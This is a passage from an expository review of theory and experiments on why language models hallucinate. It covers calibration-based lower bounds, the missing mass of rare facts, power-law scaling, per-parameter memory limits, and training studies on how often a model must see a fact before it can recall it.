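Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to such texts, but they make up only 50% of the source. Setting f to two thirds lowers the 60% to 50% and reduces the loss by about 0.02, measured with natural logarithms. Training therefore pushes against overconfidence and, by the same reasoning, against underconfidence.

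The theorem requires only this weak form of calibration, which concerns one threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would satisfy it.

Low loss alone does not establish a floor. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that writes the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time and is badly miscalibrated, yet its loss is at most log 100 higher than the ordinary model's, or 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. Further training would remove this behavior, since writing "yay" less often lowers the loss. The floor therefore applies to models trained close to a minimum of the loss.

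The argument also treats the corpus and the source as interchangeable, but training minimises the average loss over the corpus. A model that fitted its corpus perfectly, giving no probability to anything else, would have the lowest possible training loss. Its miscalibration with respect to the source would equal the missing mass, and the floor would disappear. To check for this, an auditor would have to compare the model's output with fresh text from the source.

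Direct evidence on real models is limited. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala use the same chart but note that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration, which applies to facts in freely written text. Measuring that kind would mean grouping all the ways of stating each fact, which they say may be intractable.

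### When new statements are nearly always false

Das and Srivastava ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Their answer uses the innovation rate, the probability that a model outputs a statement absent from its training data. They keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, and assume the source contains at most K facts.

Their main theorem states that a model with a positive innovation rate has a positive hallucination rate with probability at least 1 − K/u, where u is the number of unseen statements. The proof is short:

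1. Let q be the probability that an unseen statement is a fact, given the training data. By assumption it is the same for all of them.
2. The expected number of unseen facts is then u·q. It can't exceed K, so q is at most K/u.
3. A model with a positive innovation rate gives some probability to at least one unseen statement.
4. That statement is a hallucination with probability 1 − q, which is at least 1 − K/u.

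With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, the probability is at least 99.9999%. But the theorem guarantees only that the hallucination rate is above zero. A further result bounds the rate itself. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ·u))

For the same numbers and 99% confidence, a model with an innovation rate of 5% has a hallucination rate of at least 4.9995%.

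Das and Srivastava conclude that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination "once innovation occurs". That condition matters because the innovation rate depends on the data. A memoriser has an innovation rate of zero at any corpus size. For a calibrated model, the rate is close to the missing mass, which falls as the corpus grows. If all questions are equally likely, the missing mass is only 0.0045% with ten examples per question. The bound shows that hallucination persists as long as innovation does, but it doesn't establish how much innovation would remain with a large corpus.

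They also derive a bound from the missing mass, and it does not depend on corpus size:

hallucination rate ≥ missing mass/(K + 1) − 1/(δ·u) − miscalibration

With a million facts, a trillion unseen statements and a missing mass of 0.2, this gives a floor of about two in ten million for a calibrated model. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's corresponding bound starts at 0.2 but falls with every document, and at 99% confidence it reaches zero at about 2,000 documents. With their added assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected probability in the source, the floor is 0.1998 regardless of corpus size.

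Most of the floor therefore comes from that extra assumption. Without it, a single unseen fact could be very common in the source. A calibrated model might group this fact with a million seen facts and give each an equal share, so that nearly all of the missing mass went to facts it had seen. The factor 1/(K + 1) allows for this worst case. Das and Srivastava have shown that the floor stays positive under weaker assumptions, but a rate of two in ten million would hardly matter to anyone using the model.

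### If some unseen statements are more likely than others

Each of these theorems assumes that the training data give little or no reason to prefer one unseen statement to another. Kalai and colleagues make this assumption by drawing the answers independently. This applies the zero-width kernel to facts instead of contexts, and rules out generalisation by definition.

The effect of the assumption is easier to see in a formula that doesn't use it. If everything in the training data is true, only new statements can be false, so

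expected hallucination rate = innovation rate × (1 − t)

where t is the average probability, given the training data, that a new statement from the model is true. More frequent statements count for more in the average. The theorems make t tiny by assumption. For an unseen person's birthday t is 1/365, and the assumption is reasonable.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails completely for sums. A program that adds correctly and prints only sums absent from the corpus has an innovation rate of 100% and a t of 1, so it never states anything false. Under the assumption, almost everything it printed would be wrong.

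Many facts are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for these, and mention "predictable eaters", whose habits a model could learn. Suppose everyone has a usual lunch and eats it on nine days out of ten. For a day that the corpus doesn't cover, a calibrated model would name the usual lunch 90% of the time and be right in 90% of those cases. It would almost always be wrong when it named anything else, so t is about 0.81. With a singleton rate of 50%, the hallucination rate would be roughly 10%, compared with nearly 50% if lunches were unpredictable.

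One fact can also imply another. If the corpus mentions the tuna sandwich once, it follows that Alexa Wilkins has eaten at that restaurant. A model could correctly state this without having seen it in the corpus.

The relaxed versions of the theorems allow unseen statements to be only slightly predictable. In Das and Srivastava's rate bound, the 99% guarantee fails once any unseen statement has a 1% chance of being true given the training data. The expected rate is less sensitive to predictability. If no unseen statement has more than a 1% chance of being true, at least 99% of new statements are still false on average.

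Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace the assumption of equal likelihood for some unseen statements. They point out that the original assumptions would make scientific discovery practically impossible for any learning method, since a model could give almost no probability to unseen truths. Their version adds a "frontier" of statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle, each with a probability of being true between α and β. All other unseen statements remain as unpredictable as before.

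Within the frontier, a model makes between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) true new statements for each false one, on average. If α and β are both 0.5, it averages one discovery per hallucination. If both are 0.1, it averages one discovery for every nine hallucinations.

The singleton rate then limits discoveries as well as errors. Suppose it is 0.2, α is 0.1 and β is 0.3. If a calibrated model draws all its new statements from the frontier, and the small correction terms are negligible, 2% to 6% of its output will be discoveries and 14% to 18% will be hallucinations. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models on materials science and genomics data, and found that a higher singleton rate led to more correct discoveries.

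## What a larger corpus changes, and the limit set by model memory

For arbitrary facts, the lowest error that a calibrated model can guarantee is close to the missing mass. A larger corpus lowers the missing mass, at a rate that depends on how evenly mentions are spread across facts. The decline would be exponential if every fact were equally common, but it is much slower in real text, where a few facts appear very often and a great many appear rarely.

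### The decline under a power law

Theorists usually describe this unevenness with a power law. Suppose the i-th most common fact makes up a share

pᵢ = C / iᵃ

of all statements in the source, where a is greater than 1 and C makes the shares add up to 1. The closer a is to 1, the more of the total belongs to rare facts. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law.

A corpus of n independent statements misses a given fact with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, or about e^(−n·pᵢ). Facts with a share well above 1/n are therefore almost certainly in the corpus, and facts with a share well below 1/n almost certainly aren't. The boundary is at rank r = (C·n)^(1/a), where pᵢ equals 1/n. The facts beyond it have a total share of about C / ((a − 1)·r^(a−1)), and putting in the value of r gives

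missing mass ≈ constant × n^−(1 − 1/a)

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derived this curve for a learner that only recalls its training examples, as the Rote Memorizer of Suzuki and colleagues does. The learner returns "undefined" for a new example, which Hutter counts as an error, so the curve measures missing knowledge rather than false statements. Replacing the sharp boundary with an integral gives the constant, which is 0.69 for a = 2 and 1.12 for a = 1.1.

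| a | Missing mass, 10⁶ statements | 10⁹ statements | 10¹² statements | Ten times the data divides it by | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.002% | 0.00007% | 3.2 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.009% | 2.2 | 8 times |
| 1.1 | 32% | 17% | 9% | 1.2 | 2,048 times |

Later work reaches the same exponent from other starting points. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives it for a learner that masters situations as they occur. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, also consider a model that learns a pattern only after m appearances. The exponent stays the same, but the boundary moves as if the corpus were m times smaller. If a is 2 and a fact must appear 100 times, the share of statements about unlearned facts is, at every corpus size, roughly ten times what it would be if one appearance were enough.

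People may ask about some facts more or less often than the corpus mentions them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a formula that separates how often something occurs in the data from how much it matters, and it can also be applied to questions. Suppose the frequencies of facts in the corpus and in questions follow power laws over the same ranking, with exponents a and b. The share of questions about facts missing from the corpus then falls as n^−((b−1)/a), where n is the corpus size. With a = 2, ten times as much text divides that share by 10 when b is 3, because users mostly ask about well-known things, but by only 1.8 when b is 1.5.

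New text also keeps adding rare facts. The number of distinct facts in n statements grows as n^(1/a), an instance of Heaps' law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2026) uses Heaps' law as a step between word frequencies and the learning curves of language models. With a = 1.1, ten times as much text contains about eight times as many distinct facts, but the missing mass falls by only a fifth. As the corpus grows, the share of distinct facts that appear exactly once approaches 1/a, which is half for a = 2 and 91% for a = 1.1. The singleton rate still falls because it divides the number of these facts by the number of statements, which grows faster.

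*Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that if the number of facts is finite, the power-law decline eventually becomes exponential. This happens only when the corpus is large enough to include the rarest facts, which takes more than a trillion statements for a million facts and a = 2.

The value of a for real facts is also hard to know. A model's loss often falls as a power of the amount of data, but the exponent needn't come from fact frequencies. *Learning curves theory of hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* derives learning curves for text generated by artificial grammars. For next-token prediction on this text, the exponent depends only on the grammar's hierarchical structure, so making some rules much more common than others doesn't change it.

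### Text that adds no facts

The formula counts independent statements, but much of a corpus consists of copies. Photocopying every notice in the earlier sample of ten birthday notices would leave no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would drop from 30% to zero, although the sample would name nobody new. Keeping only one notice per person would leave five notices, all singletons, and raise the estimate to 100%. Deduplication therefore gives a usable singleton count only if it removes copies and keeps independent mentions of the same fact.

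Copies are hard to recognise when the wording differs. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) used a small model to turn each of about 190 million already deduplicated web documents into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour. As samples grew to about a million documents, this distance shrank along a predictable curve. In samples of more than 10 million, it shrank much faster, so near-duplicates in meaning were more common than one would have predicted from the smaller samples.

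The same study proposes a formula for how many documents a model effectively learns from:

effective number = n / (1 + ρ·(n − 1)/K)

Here K is the effective number of distinct meanings, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similarly the model learns from two documents with the same meaning. With K = 100 million and ρ = 0.5, a corpus of 10 billion documents counts as about 196 million, and further repetition could not raise that figure above 200 million. Kazdan and colleagues found that ρ rises with a model's ability. For example, a stronger model adjusts its parameters in similar ways for a text and its translation. The formula concerns the training signal as a whole, so it is only a rough guide to how many facts a corpus covers.

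Synthetic text has the same problem at a smaller corpus size. In a corpus of 44 million documents that software had rewritten from web pages, near-duplicates began to multiply at about a tenth of the size at which they did in ordinary web text. Rewriting can't supply a birthday that was never recorded, and if the software makes one up, it adds a false statement to the corpus. Restating a rare fact can still be useful, because a model often has to be trained on a fact many times before it can recall it.

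Kazdan and colleagues note that the first Llama models were trained on about one trillion tokens and the Llama 4 models on up to 40 trillion. If all the additional text had been independent, it would have cut the missing mass by a factor of 6.3 for a = 2, but only 1.4 for a = 1.1. Halving the missing mass from there would take four times as much text for a = 2. For a = 1.1 it would take some 80 quadrillion tokens, or about ten million for every person alive, which is more than any realistic supply of human text.

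A larger corpus also won't cover events that happen after developers collect it. The derivation doesn't account for this limit because it assumes one fixed source.

### What it costs to remember

These calculations assume that a model remembers every fact in its corpus. The Rote Memorizer does so by definition, but a language model has a fixed number of parameters. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) calculate how much memory a model needs to distinguish the facts it has seen from everything else.

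The analysis treats recall as membership testing. Out of a large set of plausible claims, n chosen at random are facts. Training turns these facts into a memory state, such as a model's parameters. Given any claim, the model uses this state to produce a confidence between 0 and 1 that the claim is a fact. All other claims count as non-facts, including true ones that never appeared in training. Rejecting an unfamiliar claim is therefore always correct, so missing data can't cause an error. Hallucination here means high confidence in a non-fact.

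The central result is a rate-distortion theorem, which relates the amount of stored information to the errors it leaves. When facts are a tiny fraction of plausible claims, the least memory per fact is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

where P is the distribution of the model's responses to facts and Q the distribution of its responses to non-facts. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model responds to both in the same way, and it grows as the responses become easier to tell apart.

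If a model must accept every fact and may accept 1% of non-facts, the probability of "accept" is 1 under P and 0.01 under Q, so the memory required is log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits per fact. A counting argument gives the same number. A memory state that accepts a random 1% of claims has a 0.01ⁿ chance of accepting all n facts. It therefore takes about 100ⁿ possible states to make it likely that one accepts all n facts, and specifying one of those states takes n·log₂ 100, or 6.6n, bits.

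| Non-facts accepted | Bits per fact, accepting all facts | Bits per fact, accepting 90% of facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| one in a million | 19.9 | 17.5 |

If a model accepts every fact, each tenfold cut in false acceptances requires another 3.3 bits per fact. A model can also reduce false acceptances without more memory by forgetting some facts. With 3.3 bits per fact, it can accept every fact and 10% of non-facts, or half of the facts and only 0.25% of non-facts. Accepting no non-facts would require an exact list, which takes about 31 bits per fact for 10,000 facts among 10¹³ possible claims. This figure rises without limit as the number of possible claims grows.

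A false acceptance rate of 1% is high when there are many wrong answers. At that rate, a model would accept an average of three or four of the 365 possible birthdays for a person it has never encountered. To accept a date for only about one unknown person in a hundred, it must accept no more than one wrong claim in 36,500, which requires 15.2 bits per known birthday.

The memory needed for each fact has two parts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses a counting argument to show that storing one of V possible values takes log₂ V bits per fact, which is 8.5 bits for a date. The model uses the other 6.6 bits to recognise whether it has stored a given person's birthday. A model that did without those 6.6 bits could give the right date for everyone in its corpus, but it would also give a date for people who aren't in it.

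### Why the errors are confident

Guo and Li prove that when a model has limited memory and the penalty for a wrong score is log-loss, −ln(confidence) for a fact and −ln(1 − confidence) for a non-fact, the most efficient strategy is to give every fact the same high confidence, give that same confidence to a fraction q of non-facts, and give all other non-facts zero. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. Showing uncertainty by giving doubtful claims a middling score is less efficient.

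For example, if the average loss is 0.105 on facts and 0.023 on non-facts, the optimal model gives every fact a confidence of 0.9. It also gives 1% of non-facts a confidence of 0.9, so any threshold that accepts the facts accepts those non-facts too.

One of Guo and Li's constructions shows how such errors arise. A fixed rule assigns each claim a long list of random numbers. The memory holds a single list, chosen so that combining it with any fact's list gives zero, in arithmetic with 101 possible results. About one in 101 non-facts also gives zero by chance. The memory contains nothing that distinguishes these non-facts from facts, so the model accepts both with equal confidence.

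A model can therefore still make confident errors even when it saw every fact in training and rejecting an unfamiliar claim would always have been correct. The theorem describes the best strategy for a given amount of memory. It doesn't prove that any particular model has too little, and a model with 31 bits to spare for each identifier in the example above could store the exact list.

### Random strings, identifiers and ISBNs

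Guo and Li first tested the prediction on small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The facts were 15,145 random 15-letter strings, out of 26¹⁵ possible ones. They trained networks with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters to score strings. In each of 30,000 rounds, they showed each network all the facts and an equal number of new random non-facts. They also varied how much errors on facts counted relative to errors on non-facts. They then tested each network on all the facts and 200,000 non-facts.

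Most non-facts received scores near zero, but some received the same high scores as facts. The information in the networks' scores was about 12% above the minimum that the theorem requires for their error rates, so the networks used their memory almost optimally. This gap grew to 40–45% in runs where facts made up 30% of all strings, which is unsurprising because the theorem assumes that facts are rare. Giving more weight to errors on facts made the networks more confident about facts but also made them accept many more non-facts.

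A second set of experiments started from Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with about two billion parameters. Guo and Li kept those parameters fixed and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Each run had 10,000 facts, which were either random 13-digit identifiers or real ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs began with the same four digits as real ones and had a valid check digit, so the model couldn't use the most obvious patterns to tell them apart.

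All twelve runs, which covered two adapter sizes and four error weightings, showed the predicted group of non-facts that the model confidently accepted. Their scores carried 14–22% more information than the minimum for their error rates, and ISBNs were no different from random identifiers in this respect. Pretraining sped up learning but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off.

In one ISBN run, the adapter stored about 3.4 bits per fact. With that much memory, even an optimal model that accepted every fact would also accept about 9% of non-facts. But the adapter probably had not run out of room, because it used only about 0.16 bits of each of its 208,896 parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have held 42 bits per fact, more than enough for an exact list of the random identifiers. Some of the errors in these runs therefore came from how much was stored during training, not from a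 hard limit on storage.

### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by training models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a random date and place of birth, university, field of study and employer, which together hold about 47 bits. It also gave the city where the person worked, which was determined by the employer. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits had no effect, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

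Other experiments train models on random tokens instead of language. Morris and colleagues measured how many fewer bits it took to encode such data with the trained model's help. Random tokens contain no patterns, so any saving must come from memory. They found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) followed this method in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* and measured 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the parameters of a small model, and between 2.0 and 3.4 for LoRA adapters.

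| Study | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random tokens | 2.0–3.4 |
| Guo and Li, adapters | Identifiers and ISBNs | 0.17–0.27 |

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels, so the figure depends on the task and training method as well as the model.

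Guo and Li attribute their adapters' low figures to the restricted form of LoRA updates, but Tan and colleagues' results suggest that placement and the length of training matter too. Guo and Li attached their adapters to attention layers. On a similar pretrained model, Tan and colleagues found that such adapters stored 0.53 bits per parameter, compared with 2.27 for adapters on the layers that process each token separately.

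At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. It is also enough to store about 920 million birthdays at 15.2 bits each, so memory may not seem to be a serious constraint.

Models use their memory far less efficiently when trained on ordinary data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about random facts that each appeared too rarely to be useful. When a model was trained on each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, to about 0.05 bits per parameter. At that capacity, the 7-billion-parameter model would have room for only 23 million birthdays. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of 2. With 1,000 exposures, the loss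 was only a factor of 1.3 even without the token.

A model's memory must also hold grammar and everything else that helps it predict text, which leaves less room for facts. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) argues that models learn common language patterns first and then facts, in order of frequency. Guo and Li report an experiment from that work with 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, answered correctly for only about 40% of the people who appeared four times in training, and a model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. Both models wrote fluent but false profiles of people who were in their training data.

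### Which limit applies

Zou and colleagues treat data, model size and the amount of training as separate limits on how far down the ranking of facts a model can learn, and argue that the tightest limit largely determines the error. The birthday figures allow a worked example. Suppose a corpus holds a trillion independent statements, each fact takes up 15.2 bits, and a model stores the most common facts first.

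If a is 2, the corpus contains only about 1.4 million distinct facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 11 million parameters could store them all, so memory is not the constraint for any modern model. The corpus is the constraint, but its missing mass is less than one in a million. If a is 1.1, the missing mass is still 9%, and the corpus contains about 100 billion distinct facts, so model size becomes important.

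| Model, with a = 1.1 | Facts it can store | Share of statements about facts it lacks | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 0.05 bits each | 23 million | 17% | memory |
| 7 billion parameters, 2 bits each | 920 million | 12% | memory |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bits each | 130 billion | 9% | data |

The last two rows use an optimistic estimate of model memory. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from facts that models saw 1,000 times, but most distinct facts in such a corpus appear only once. Repeating the corpus during training gives a model more chances to store a rare fact but doesn't add missing facts.

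Evidence from released models suggests that a model's size limits how well it can recall rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, excluding any whose answers a model could work out. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

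Larger models often train on more text, so the first result doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of data. The second result is more informative because training corpora grew a great deal over the years. If missing data had been the main constraint, newer models should have known more rare facts than older ones of the same size. However, the added text may have contained few new facts, especially if much of it was synthetic or code.

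Li's hardest questions include some about computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both such a person's field and one real paper, system, employer or co-author. These scientists' papers are public, so a corpus may well include them, and more parameters or more repetition could help a model answer.

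## Tests in trained models

The lower bounds on hallucination are theorems. Experiments cannot refute them, but can show whether real models meet their assumptions and how far the models' error rates exceed the bounds. Training on invented facts gives researchers the most control, since they can make sure that no fact follows from another. A real corpus gives them less control because its common and rare facts differ in more than frequency.

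### Varying the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested Kalai and Vempala's bound by training models on data with different singleton rates. Their paper, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, was published in *PNAS* in February 2026. Their first experiments used facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, and the film's title, director, genre and year. To make some facts more common than others, they copied each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution (a power law under which most numbers are small and a few are very large). They then picked 10,000 statements at random from the resulting pool. By changing the distribution's shape, they could set the singleton rate anywhere from about 0 to 100%.

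The tests used bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Such a model can hallucinate by joining parts of two facts. For example, if two films have the same director, it can give the cast and title of one followed by the genre and year of the other. After training, each model generated 10,000 lists, and any list that didn't match a real fact counted as a hallucination.

As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. At a singleton rate of 20%, the hallucination rate would therefore be about 10%, half the minimum that Kalai and colleagues give in their birthday example. But their figure assumes a well-calibrated model, and the bound is lower for a miscalibrated one.

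If every statement in the training data is a singleton, then by the Good–Turing estimate nearly all the probability in the source belongs to facts the model has never seen, so a calibrated model would almost never repeat a training statement. If a bigram model repeats training statements half the time, its miscalibration is about 50%, and the floor on its hallucination rate falls from 100% to about 50%. In general, a slope of one half satisfies the bound if miscalibration is at least half the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate.

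A memoriser satisfies the bound with a hallucination rate of zero at every singleton rate, so the bound doesn't predict a slope of one half or any other slope. Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment with lists of biographical details and found that models that used at least three preceding items rarely produced anything new. Miao and Kearns report that the size of the effect varied with the type of model and the data, so they treated the bound as a guide and did not strictly check the inequality. With 10,000 statements, the correction for sampling error is about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, so these experiments are a fairly imprecise test.

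### Repeating some facts on purpose

Miscalibration lowers the floor on the hallucination rate, so Miao and Kearns tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models. In the bigram models, adding an extra count for each pair of neighbouring items in about 6% of the training statements halved the hallucination rate in some runs. Doing this for all the statements had no effect, because the extra counts cancelled out when the program turned counts into probabilities.

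They then fine-tuned four small transformers, which means they trained existing models further, on biographies of invented people. The singleton rate in this data ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less when they wrote biographies freely. These models also learned faster and gave better answers when given a name and asked for a detail such as the birthday.

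This agrees with the theorem but doesn't isolate the effect of the missing mass. Every training set had 10,000 biographies, so a lower singleton rate also meant fewer people to memorize and more repetitions of each. At the lowest rate, the data covered fewer than 5,800 different people, compared with nearly 10,000 at the highest. The smaller set would be easier for a model with limited memory, of the kind Guo and Li studied, to memorize, even if the test covered only people in the training data.

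To test repetition, Miao and Kearns trained T5-Small on data with a singleton rate of 28%. In the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The model had not learned more facts, since its accuracy on prompted questions stayed roughly the same. In a run without repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly. Miao and Kearns suggest that the model hallucinated less because it wrote more often about facts it had learned with high confidence. They also warn that such a model may keep bringing up the repeated facts.

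The effect depended on the type of model and on when the repetition happened. The T5 models are encoder–decoder networks, in which one part processes the whole input before another generates the output. The GPT-2 models have only a decoder, as do most current language models.

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | little or no change in hallucination | less hallucination |
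| GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large | 8–10% less hallucination | more hallucination |

Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four. The theorem can't explain these differences because it doesn't account for architecture or training order. Raising miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate, but the actual rate can stay well above that minimum, or even rise if the model becomes more confident in false statements. The benefit was 8–10% rather than 40% for the models most like current ones.

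### New statements and false statements

In Das and Srivastava's lists of biographical details, every list missing from the training data was also missing from the full set of facts, so the innovation rate and the hallucination rate were identical. This is unsurprising, because a random combination of a name, a birthday and an employer almost never describes a real person.

They next trained n-gram models on ordinary text, using 2,350 customer reviews of up to 20 words each, and varied the number of preceding words that a model used from one to six. To measure hallucination, they judged by hand whether each of about 900 generated texts "could be a review", and asked four language models whether each text was a review. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate.

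But this question only measures plausibility. "The battery died after a week" could be a review whether or not any battery died, so the judges would have accepted a plausible falsehood. They would also have rejected harmless gibberish.

The two rates also match closely in large part because n-gram models are weak and tend either to copy or to write something incoherent. If judges reject nine in ten new texts, the hallucination rate is 72% when the innovation rate is 80%, and 18% when it is 20%. A modern language model can write any number of new reviews that a judge would accept, so on this test it would have a high innovation rate and a hallucination rate near zero. The experiment therefore doesn't support a link between new statements and false ones, except where the facts are arbitrary.

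### How often a model must see a fact

A model can fail to learn a fact that is in its training corpus. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed how small transformers learned six randomly chosen details about each of many invented people. They tested each model on wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a memorised sentence. They compared its loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest possible loss for a model that has learned how common each birthplace or employer is but nothing about any individual.

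The models reached this baseline quickly and then stayed there for a long time. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, and the models began to learn which details belonged to whom only after it ended. The delay seems to occur because a model must first learn to attend to the name when it predicts a detail. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

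Making some people more common than others in the training data shortened the plateau, but the model then learned about the rest more slowly. In one run, each of 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as each of 120,000 other people. The final model did well on the celebrities but got only about 50% of the others' details right, although all of those details were in its training data. Further training on the less common people raised the figure to nearly 70%, so the errors can't all have been due to a lack of storage capacity.

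Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on 16,000 people who appeared in no biography. They use "hallucination" to mean overconfidence about such people, which raises the loss above the baseline. This overconfidence appeared shortly after the plateau, as the models began to learn about individuals. A model on the plateau also hallucinates in the ordinary sense, since any birthday it gives for an unknown person is almost certainly wrong. After the plateau, the models became more confident in these guesses, though they remained less confident on average than they were about people they had seen.

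This kind of miscalibration doesn't reduce errors, because moving probability from one guessed birthday to another leaves the chance of being right at about one in 365. The repetition that Miao and Kearns used could reduce errors because it moved probability from guesses to known facts.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, varied the number of exposures more finely. They divided invented people into nine equal groups. Each person in the first group appeared in one biography, and the number doubled with each group, up to 256. They trained small transformers either on the biographies alone or on a billion-token mixture of 7% biographies and 93% web text.

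Models trained on the mixture rarely learned a fact that appeared eight times or fewer. Their recall rose from 20% at about 10 exposures to 80% at about 100. Models trained on biographies alone needed fewer exposures. The table shows the results for the mixture alongside the share of people and of biographies in each range.

| Biographies per person | Share of people | Share of all biographies | Facts recalled |
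|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 44% | 3% | few |
| 16 to 64 | 33% | 22% | some |
| 128 or 256 | 22% | 75% | most |

One biography in 511 is a singleton, so the singleton rate is about 0.2% and the floor is close to zero. Yet the model lacks most of the facts about 44% of the people. If users asked about everyone equally often, the error rate would be far above the floor. But that 44% would account for only 3% of questions if users asked about people in proportion to how many biographies each person has.

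The theorem still holds, because it sets only a minimum. But the number of facts seen too rarely to learn predicts actual errors better than the number seen exactly once. The number of exposures needed to learn a fact varies. Lu and Zhang's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and much larger models may need fewer exposures.

Their main purpose was to study a training method that uses less compute by rounding numbers to 4 bits during most of the arithmetic. In the web-text mixture, models trained this way needed 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, while their loss on held-out web text was only 2% higher. With biographies alone, they needed 1.3 times as many exposures, and the loss differed by 0.5%. Average loss is therefore a poor guide to how well a model recalls rare facts, because common text dominates the average.

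How well a model learns a fact depends on how varied the mentions of it are as well as how many there are, so ten copies of one sentence help less than ten independent mentions. Earlier experiments with invented biographies, which *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews, found that a model could learn to answer questions about a fact only if its training data stated the fact in several different wordings. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested facts taught one after another. It reports that a model trained on repeated statements answered only 2.9% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly after learning the twentieth, compared with 36.8% for a model trained on varied examples.

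### Counting documents about a fact

With a real corpus, researchers first have to find out how often each fact appears. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, the largest model they tested on a public corpus, has 176 billion parameters. On the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, it correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

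To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered questions from a second test when they could see the background text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. This makes it unlikely that the questions about rare facts were badly written or ambiguous. It doesn't show that rare facts are as easy to recall as common ones, since people could consult the text.

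A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. Researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of the corpus. The second model was much less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so the deletion made little difference there. Both models answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. But because the experiment removed all the relevant documents, it doesn't show how much accuracy would improve if a fact went from ten documents to a hundred.

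The counts are also noisy. The researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, and only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% had some relevant information. Of ten documents counted as relevant, therefore, only three or four may contain the fact.

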